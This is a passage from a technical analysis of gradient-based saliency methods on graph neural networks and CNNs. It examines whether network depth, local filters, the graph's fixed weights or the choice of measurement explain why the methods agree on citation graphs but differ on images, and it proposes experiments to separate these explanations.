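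| Task | Graph layers | ReLUs, at most | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection: how far is a node from an infected one? | 2 | 3 | 0.00, 0.23, 0.90 | 1.00, 0.58, 0.59 |
| House-Color: which colour is the uniform house? | 2 | 3 | 0.00, 0.80 | 0.00, – |
| Shapes: where in a house is the node? | 3 | 4 | 0.30, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.65, 0.84, 0.73 |
| Grid: does the graph contain a grid? | 3 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
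| Stars: how many stars are there? | 3 | 4 | 0.70, 0.19, – | 0.72, 0.28, – |
| Grid-House: one pattern or both? | 4 | 6 | 0.91, 0.14 | 0.91, 0.14 |

(For Shapes, the values are for the three classes of nodes inside a house.)

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient differ most in the shallowest GCN. For infected nodes in the Infection task, the expected explanation is the node itself, which guided backpropagation always ranked first and the plain gradient always ranked last. In the deepest GCN, the two methods had almost the same plausibility. If depth were the main cause of disagreement, we would expect the difference to grow with depth.

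The tasks differ in more than depth, since Infection and Shapes, which have the large gaps, involve classifying nodes, while the other four involve classifying whole graphs. The Infection result is especially important because it comes from a two-layer GCN that classifies nodes, as on the citation graphs. One difference from the citation graphs is that each Infection node has only two features, infected and healthy, so neighbouring nodes can be exact opposites and activate different hidden units. This is less likely when features are spread over hundreds of words.

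A simpler possible explanation is that the scores kept the signs of the derivatives, since plausibility close to 0 is suspicious for a score meant to measure magnitude. Suppose two nodes in a house have derivatives of −0.9 and −0.8 and a node outside it has 0.1. Ranking by absolute value puts both house nodes first and gives a plausibility of 1, while ranking by signed value puts them last and gives 0. Longa and colleagues mention the largest magnitude over a node's features as a possible way to get one score, so there is some doubt about whether they removed the signs throughout. If they kept them, part of the gap between the methods could come from the handling of negative values. Recomputing the scores with absolute values would show whether it does.

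Methods with similar plausibility can also differ in fidelity, Longa and colleagues' second measure. Fidelity compares the prediction on the full graph with the predictions after keeping or removing the nodes above a series of score thresholds. On the Grid-House GCN, where plausibility was nearly equal, fidelity was 0.07 for both classes with the plain gradient but 0.22 and 0.19 with guided backpropagation (higher is better).

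The methods may still have ranked the nodes in the same order. The scores (1, 0.9, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0.1, 0) have the same order, but a threshold of 0.5 keeps three nodes in the first case and one in the second. Llorente and colleagues delete a fixed percentage of neighbours, so such differences in spread don't affect their test.

The type of layer may matter too. A Chebyshev network combines information from several links away in one layer and, unlike a GCN, uses fixed weights of both signs. On the Grid task, plausibility in a two-layer Chebyshev network was 0.49 for the plain gradient and 0.91 for guided backpropagation. This gap was much larger than in the three-layer GCN, and two other networks built from GCN layers had almost no gap. On Shapes, though, the gap was larger in the GCN than in the Chebyshev network, so the sign of the fixed weights can't fully explain it.

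Differentiating with respect to edges instead of nodes often made a bigger difference than changing the ReLU rule. Longa and colleagues took the plain gradient with respect to each edge's weight and gave every node the average score of its edges. This raised plausibility from 0.61 to 0.95 for the GCN on Grid, and from 0.14 to 0.84 on the second class of Grid-House.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) introduced GraphXAI, a software library for such benchmarks, in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. They tested eight methods, including the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, on a GCN and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' features instead of averaging them. Both networks had three layers with 16 hidden units per layer. Three layers with ReLUs between them have at least two ReLU masks.

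SubgraphX, which searches for an important connected subgraph, was the best method on average. The plain gradient came second in a test of how well the highest-scoring parts preserve the prediction. When the methods scored individual features, the plain gradient came first in that test but beat random scores by only 0.001. Ranking first among saliency methods is therefore weak evidence that a map is useful.

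GraphXAI's accuracy score is also a coarse way to compare two maps. It takes the top 25% of nodes and divides the number that are in the planted pattern by the number that are in the top 25%, the pattern or both. If the pattern has five nodes in a graph of 40, even a perfect ranking scores 5/10 = 0.5. Two methods that choose the same ten nodes get the same score, even if they rank them differently.

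### Why a network may not use the planted pattern

Llorente and colleagues avoided planted patterns because a network may learn to use other nodes. Agarwal and colleagues add that several patterns may each be enough to predict a label, and that a poorly performing network may rely on something else. A map that marks the planted pattern would then misrepresent what the network uses.

Longa and colleagues found several ways this can happen. In the Grid task, the planted pattern is a 3 × 3 grid, and the random part of the graph contains no squares. A network could therefore recognise the class from a single square, and an accurate map would then leave out much of the grid.

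A network with two classes can also learn the features of only one class and choose the other whenever those features are absent, which Longa and colleagues call laziness. On House-Color, no combination of network and saliency method did well on both colours, although the two classes are equally difficult. The researchers conclude that some networks learned to recognise only blue houses and others only green ones. For the class chosen by default, the graph may contain no pattern for a saliency map to highlight.

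They tested the Stars networks more directly by giving them only the planted stars, without the random graph. Every network predicted the class for three or four stars, whether there were one, two, three or four. The stars alone were therefore not enough for correct predictions, even though the networks had at least 99% accuracy on the full graphs. These networks used sum pooling, which makes the output depend on the number of nodes, and removing the random graph greatly reduced that number.

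Comparing methods by plausibility is still useful when the ground truth is wrong. If two methods have different plausibility on the same nodes, their maps must differ, whatever the network uses. But the score can't show which map is more accurate.

A parameter randomisation test would avoid the need for a ground truth. On Shapes, for example, one could check whether guided backpropagation still marks the houses in an untrained GCN. If it did, its high plausibility would come mainly from the shape of the graph. (GraphXAI includes random maps as a reference, but they show only whether a method does better than noise.)

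Testing whether the map changes with the class would be less conclusive, because different classes can share the same important patterns. Llorente and colleagues raise this objection to contrastivity, a score that rewards such changes. In Shapes, for example, the expected explanation for all three classes of house nodes is the whole house.

### Depth and over-smoothing

The graph networks in these comparisons have between one and five graph layers, depending largely on the task. Longa and colleagues looked for the simplest network that reached 95% training accuracy. They also merged some of the distance classes from an earlier version of the Infection task, which let them use two layers instead of four. Neither they nor Llorente and colleagues compared the methods at several depths on the same task, so their results can't isolate the effect of depth.

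Graph networks often need only a few layers, and adding more can make them worse. Kipf and Welling got their best results on citation graphs with two or three layers, and found that networks with more than seven could be hard to train without residual connections. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* describes one reason deeper networks can do worse, called over-smoothing. Repeated averaging makes the features of different nodes too similar to distinguish.

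The path of three documents shows how this happens. If only document 1 contains a certain word, and we ignore the weights and ReLUs, each layer multiplies that word's column by Â.

| Graph layers | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.340 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.301 | 0.350 | 0.270 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.350 | 0.285 |

The difference between documents 1 and 3 halves with every layer. After ten layers, it is about 0.001, although only one of them contained the word. The values approach a fixed pattern proportional to √dᵢ, where dᵢ is the number of links plus one. The averaging step tends to have this effect, but trained weights can counteract it by amplifying the small differences that remain, so it need not occur in every deep GCN.

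Each row of the table also describes the backward pass, giving the factors by which deconvolution ranks the documents when it explains document 1. After ten layers, these factors are almost the same as those for explaining document 3, so the map hardly depends on which document's prediction it is meant to explain and ranks documents by their number of links.

Over-smoothing in deeper GCNs could also reduce the disagreement between the other methods about which neighbours matter. Adding layers can make node features more alike, and so make the ReLU masks more similar in the upper layers. If the features of two nodes are positive multiples of each other and the biases are zero, the same hidden units are active at both. When each layer's mask is the same at all nodes, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation rank neighbours in the same order as deconvolution. In a real network, the masks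 can still differ in the lowest layers, which receive different features at different nodes.

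## Whether depth explains the contrast

Llorente and colleagues were surprised that the four methods nearly tied, and they suggest that differences between gradient-based methods "accumulate throughout the layers of the models". The differences would therefore become large in image classifiers, which tend to be very deep, but stay much smaller in graph networks, which tend to be shallow. They call this explanation plausible but did not test it.

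For depth to explain the contrast, four things have to be true:

1. Each ReLU layer adds some difference between the methods.
2. The differences compound from layer to layer and don't cancel or level off.
3. The networks in the comparison differ enough in depth.
4. Nothing else that differs between the image results and the graph results accounts for the contrast.

Differences between saliency methods grow with depth, at least in random networks. But a single ReLU layer can already produce large differences, so shallowness alone doesn't explain why the methods' deletion scores on citation graphs match to two decimal places.

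### What one ReLU layer adds

Nie and colleagues showed that in a CNN with random weights and one ReLU layer, guided backpropagation reproduces the input photograph, while the plain gradient and deconvolution produce noise. A short calculation from the methods' definitions quantifies these differences.

Take a wide layer with random Gaussian weights. Half of its units are active, half of the backward signals are positive, and the two are independent. The plain gradient keeps the signals at the active units and deconvolution keeps the positive signals, so a quarter of the signals survive under both rules. Kept signals have the same average squared size, which gives the two methods a cosine similarity of

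(1/4) / √(1/2 · 1/2) = 1/2

Guided backpropagation keeps only the shared quarter. Its similarity to the plain gradient is

(1/4) / √(1/2 · 1/4) ≈ 0.71

Multiplying by another layer of random weights barely changes either figure. Guided backpropagation becomes less similar to the gradient as it recovers the image. With r hidden units per input value, the similarity falls to about 0.71/√(1 + r/π²). Nie and colleagues' random CNN has an r of about 20, which gives a similarity of about 0.4. A GCN on Cora has 16 hidden units for 1,433 input words, so r is close to zero and the similarity stays at 0.71.

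By this estimate, the methods should give clearly different scores to a neighbour's individual words in a random GCN with one ReLU layer. If depth alone explained the contrast, one layer should produce only a slight difference.

Training may reduce the difference between guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. The two are equal when no active unit receives a negative signal, and a trained GCN may come close to this for the class it predicts, because the units active at a document often support its predicted class. Llorente and colleagues explained only the predicted class. Explaining the runner-up class as well would show whether the agreement depends on that choice.

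A ReLU layer can also add no difference at all. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, describe a way of initialising a network so that it starts out linear despite its ReLUs. Each hidden unit has a partner that receives the same sum with the opposite sign, and the next layer gives the partners opposite weights. Since

w · ReLU(z) − w · ReLU(−z) = wz

the ReLUs have no effect on the output until training breaks the symmetry. The plain gradient is then the same for every input, and SmoothGrad equals it at any depth.

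Deconvolution also equals the plain gradient in such a network. Suppose z is −2 and the unit receives a signal of 3, so its partner receives −3. Deconvolution deletes the −3 and passes on 3. Only the partner is active, so the plain gradient passes through it alone, and the −3 becomes 3 because the partner's input is −z. Guided backpropagation gives 0, because the unit is inactive and its partner's signal is negative.

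Balduzzi and colleagues trained networks of this kind with up to 198 layers on CIFAR-10, and these networks did about as well as residual networks. Before training, three of the four methods would agree exactly on such a network at any depth.

### Whether the differences compound

In an ordinary random network without max-pooling, the calculation for deconvolution extends to any number of layers. Each ReLU layer halves its cosine similarity to the plain gradient, which is therefore

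1/2ᴸ

after L layers. This is 0.5 after one layer, 0.03 after five and practically zero after 15. For guided backpropagation, the factor per layer is roughly 0.7. Its similarity to the plain gradient is then about 0.2 after five layers and about 0.01 after 15. (These figures are less certain because guided signals become aligned with each layer's activations, so they are not independent of the masks.)

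The differences compound with depth, but they soon approach their limit. Deconvolution loses half of its similarity to the plain gradient at the first ReLU layer and nearly all of it within five, so going from five layers to 15 has almost no measurable effect.

This may also reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Nie and colleagues saw little change in how the maps looked between a three-layer CNN and a random VGG-16, but Zheng and colleagues found that guided maps in VGG-16 moved steadily closer to the photograph as more layers used the guided rule. To the eye, a noisy map with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the photograph looks about as different from it as one with a similarity of 0.01, so a visual comparison misses most of the change.

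The levelling off can come within six layers, at least under LRP-α1β0. Sixt and colleagues used this rule to pass pairs of random signals back through their six-layer CIFAR-10 network, and the median cosine similarity between the paired signals was above 0.999999 at the bottom. More layers could hardly have removed more of the later layers' influence. However, LRP-α1β0 isn't one of the four methods, and guided backpropagation and deconvolution probably converge more slowly.

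### Shattered gradients

SmoothGrad differs from the plain gradient only if adding noise to the input changes the gradient. How much the two methods differ therefore depends on how fast the gradient changes from one input to another, and depth could affect this difference if the gradient changes faster in deeper networks.

Balduzzi and colleagues studied this in random ReLU networks to learn why very deep networks are hard to train. They began with networks that take a single number as input and have 200 units in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. They call this shattering. A 50-layer network with residual connections fell in between.

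They then proved rates for fully connected networks with layers of equal width. The derivative is a sum over the paths from the output back to a given unit, counting only paths on which every unit is active. The proofs assume "typical" pairs of inputs, where each input activates half of the units in a layer and a quarter of the units are active for both. The two inputs therefore share half of their active units at each layer, so the fraction of active paths they have in common halves with each layer.

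| Network with L layers | Correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs |
|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2ᴸ |
| Residual connections, no normalisation | (3/4)ᴸ |
| Residual connections, batch normalisation, each block's output multiplied by β | roughly 1/(β√L) |

The factor of 3/4 comes from the shortcut. In each block, the shortcut and the layers it bypasses contribute equally to the size of the gradient. The two inputs share all of the shortcut's contribution but only half of the bypassed layers' contribution. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's sums to have mean zero and variance one over a batch of inputs. Combined with a small β, it keeps the correlation much higher. For a residual network of 100 layers, the exact calculation gives a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. In a plain network of that depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

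Balduzzi and colleagues also compared plain and residual convolutional networks of 2, 4, 10, 24 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10 images, all with batch normalisation. As depth increased, the gradients for different images came to resemble unrelated noise much faster in the plain networks than in the residual ones. The networks were of equivalent size, so the comparison tests the effect of depth, but it covers only the plain gradient in untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering.

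### What shattering implies for SmoothGrad

The following is an inference from the results of Balduzzi and colleagues, who did not study saliency maps. If gradients at nearby inputs become less alike with depth, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a photograph, should differ more from the plain gradient in deeper networks. This difference should grow more slowly with depth in residual networks.

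The rate of 1/2ᴸ probably overstates the effect, because a photograph and its noisy copy activate more of the same units than two typical inputs do. The assumption about typical pairs also holds on average only with batch normalisation, which the original VGG-16 lacks. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without batch normalisation, the share of units active for both inputs rises with depth, and by layer 50 nearly every unit is either always active or always inactive.

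For a wide random network without normalisation or biases, one can calculate the similarity between gradients directly. If θ is the angle between two inputs' sums at a ReLU layer, that layer multiplies the cosine similarity of their gradients by

1 − θ/π

A right angle gives 1/2, as in the theorem. But the angle shrinks from layer to layer, so the later factors are closer to 1. To go from single gradients to SmoothGrad, let c be the similarity between the gradient at the photograph and at a noisy copy, and c′ the similarity between the gradients at two noisy copies. With n copies, the similarity between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient is

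c / √( 1/n + (1 − 1/n) c′ )

The table uses 50 copies of a photograph, with noise of 15% of the pixel range. The photograph's centred pixel values have a standard deviation of 25% of that range. The last three columns are for networks without normalisation.

| ReLU layers | Typical inputs, 1/2ᴸ | Two unrelated inputs | Photograph and noisy copy | SmoothGrad and plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
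| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.00003 | 0.015 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

SmoothGrad thus fits the depth explanation much better than the other two methods. It is nearly equal to the plain gradient at first and gradually diverges from it as depth increases. This matches the GCN results, where SmoothGrad usually had the same deletion scores as the plain gradient. The scores differed more often on the GAT, which has the same depth as the GCN, so something other than depth must explain that difference.

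The calculation also suggests that the number of layers is a poor measure of depth. In Balduzzi and colleagues' 100-layer residual network with β = 0.1, the gradients at any two typical inputs have a correlation of 0.7. Setting both c and c′ to 0.7 gives a similarity of 0.83 between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, higher than in the plain network with five ReLU layers.

### How far the networks differ in depth

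A GCN with one ReLU mask and VGG-16 with 15 differ enough for depth to matter. But some of the evidence that the methods differ on images comes from much smaller networks, such as a fully connected network with two ReLU masks in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps".

Graph networks don't follow the expected order either. On the synthetic benchmarks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation disagreed most in a two-layer GCN and had almost the same plausibility in the deepest GCN. This is only weak evidence against depth as the explanation, because the tasks differed and there is some doubt about the signs, but it certainly doesn't support that explanation.

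Only layers with ReLUs count toward depth in this sense, so a transformer that uses GELU throughout has a depth of zero, however many layers it has. Any test of the depth explanation should therefore vary the number of ReLU masks and record how many routes bypass them.

### Local filters and pooling

Even if differences accumulate through depth, other features of image classifiers, such as local filters, may have a larger effect on what people see in the maps. All three maps looked like noise in Nie and colleagues' random fully connected network, which had no local filters.

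The calculation above implies that the three maps from that fully connected network differ considerably, with a cosine similarity to the plain gradient of about 0.7 for guided backpropagation and 0.5 for deconvolution. All three would still look like similar noise to an observer. Local filters make guided backpropagation's difference visible, because its map then shows a recognizable cat.

Max-pooling does the same for deconvolution, without any extra ReLU layer.

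Local filters and pooling therefore account for much of the contrast between the images that these methods produce. They explain less of the graph results. A citation network has no pooling or small patches, which removes one reason for a map to look like a picture, but the methods can still rank neighbours differently.

### The graph's fixed weights and the average over words

The fixed weights in Â better explain the agreement on graphs. When the intermediate documents have the same active units, these weights alone determine the ranking of neighbours. Two methods can then pass back signals with a cosine similarity of 0.5 and still rank the neighbours identically.

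This explanation requires the masks to be similar across documents, which is more plausible on Cora than in the synthetic infection task. The large disagreements in that task are to be expected if the masks matter. For the GAT, the explanation also requires treating the attention weights as constant.

Taking the mean over a document's words hides more of the difference. Suppose the first layer's weights are random and the vectors of surviving signals at the hidden units are (3, 0, 0, 4) under one method and (0, 5, 0, 0) under another. The vectors are at right angles, so the maps over the 1,433 words are almost unrelated. But both vectors have length 5, and with so many words the mean absolute score depends almost entirely on that length, so both methods give the neighbour nearly the same score.

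Each pixel score combines only three derivatives, so it involves no comparable averaging. A fairer comparison would divide a photograph into blocks of 22 × 22 pixels. Each block contains 1,452 numbers, about as many as a Cora document has word features. If two methods put most of their large values on the same object, their block scores could agree well even though their pixel scores don't.

The fixed weights and the averaging have different effects. When all the masks are the same, the rankings agree however one combines the words, so averaging isn't needed. Averaging helps when the masks differ, as long as the lengths of the vectors still agree.

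### Different measurements

Llorente and colleagues did not run the four methods on image classifiers. They cite "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" for the claim that the methods differ greatly there. That paper compares the maps themselves, whereas their graph results are deletion scores, so the contrast is partly between two kinds of test.

Deletion tests can give two different maps the same score. Llorente and colleagues mention the limiting case, in which all neighbours are equally important and every order of deletion gives the same curve. Another reason, suggested by Zheng and colleagues' account of guided backpropagation, is that pixels with high guided scores feed many active units, so removing them disturbs the prediction even if the map carries no information about the class. A class-insensitive map and a class-sensitive one can therefore both score well.

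Such tests on images have given mixed results. Guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient in Binder and colleagues' blurring test, but the two tied when Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to locate objects. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, and Sixt and colleagues conclude from this that the test doesn't separate methods that converge from methods that don't.

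The choice of measurement can therefore make differences on images look larger or smaller, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Binder and colleagues found that the differences can remain under a deletion test. Since measurement has this effect, nobody can tell from the existing results how large the contrast between images and graphs is.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

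Several of these explanations could be true at once, since local filters and pooling affect image maps while Â and the averaging affect graph maps. However, the explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | GCN with more ReLU layers | CNN with one ReLU layer | Deletion test on image blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | rankings of neighbours drift apart steadily | maps nearly agree | gaps between methods grow with depth |
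| Local filters and pooling | no particular change | maps already look different | no clear prediction |
| Fixed weights in Â | deconvolution keeps the graph's ranking, and the others stay close to it while the masks are similar | no prediction | gaps can remain, because images have no Â |
| Averaging over features | word scores differ more than neighbour scores | block scores agree better than pixel scores | gaps shrink as the blocks get larger |
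| Different measurements | rank correlations show disagreement even at two graph layers | direct comparisons show disagreement | methods nearly tie at every depth |

A graph experiment could train GCNs with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers on Cora and compute the rank correlation between the saliency methods' neighbour scores at each depth. Deeper networks use information from more documents, so the comparison should use the same documents at every depth, for example those within two links of the target.

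Deconvolution can be used to check the code, because in a GCN of L layers it must rank the neighbours by (Âᴸ)ₖⱼ. The plain gradient can depart from this ranking as the number of masks grows. Over-smoothing could also bring the two rankings closer again by making the masks more alike, so that the disagreement would rise at first and then fall. That pattern would contradict a simple version of the depth explanation, even though depth had caused both the rise and the fall.

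Very deep GCNs are hard to train, so a 32-layer network might be a bad classifier. Residual connections would help with training, but they would spoil the check on deconvolution, because signals that had crossed different numbers of links would add up with different vectors. A cleaner design keeps two graph layers and inserts between them ordinary ReLU layers that process each document separately. This raises the number of masks from one to 30 or more without changing Â² or the set of documents the network can reach. Deconvolution should keep exactly the same ranking however many layers are added.

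Researchers should also compare the individual word scores in each of these networks before averaging them. If the word scores differ but the rankings of neighbours agree, then Â or the averaging removes the difference. If the word scores agree as well, neither is needed to explain the matching rankings, which more likely result from training or the choice of predicted class.

The corresponding experiment for images would train CNNs with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 convolutional layers, with 64 filters per layer, on the same ten classes. Stacking 3 × 3 filters also widens the image patch that affects each unit, so a second set could add depth with 1 × 1 filters, which add ReLUs without widening the patch. Versions with and without max-pooling and residual connections would show how much each contributes. The saliency maps need to be compared directly by signed cosine similarity and by rank correlation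 of absolute values, because an observer can miss large differences between two noisy maps.

If the random-network calculation also holds for trained weights, the similarity of deconvolution and guided backpropagation to the plain gradient should drop sharply over the first few layers and then level off, while SmoothGrad's should decline more gradually. Llorente and colleagues' suggestion would be much better supported if all three methods agreed almost perfectly with the plain gradient at one ReLU layer and then declined steadily in similarity as layers were added.

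One could then run the deletion test that Llorente and colleagues used on graphs on the same CNNs. This would mean ranking the blocks of each image by their mean absolute derivative, removing them 10% at a time, and recording how often the predicted class stays the same. Blurring the blocks may give different results from replacing them with grey, so the test should use both. CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that the blocks would have to be only a few pixels wide, and 224 × 224 images would be needed to get as many blocks as a Cora document has words.
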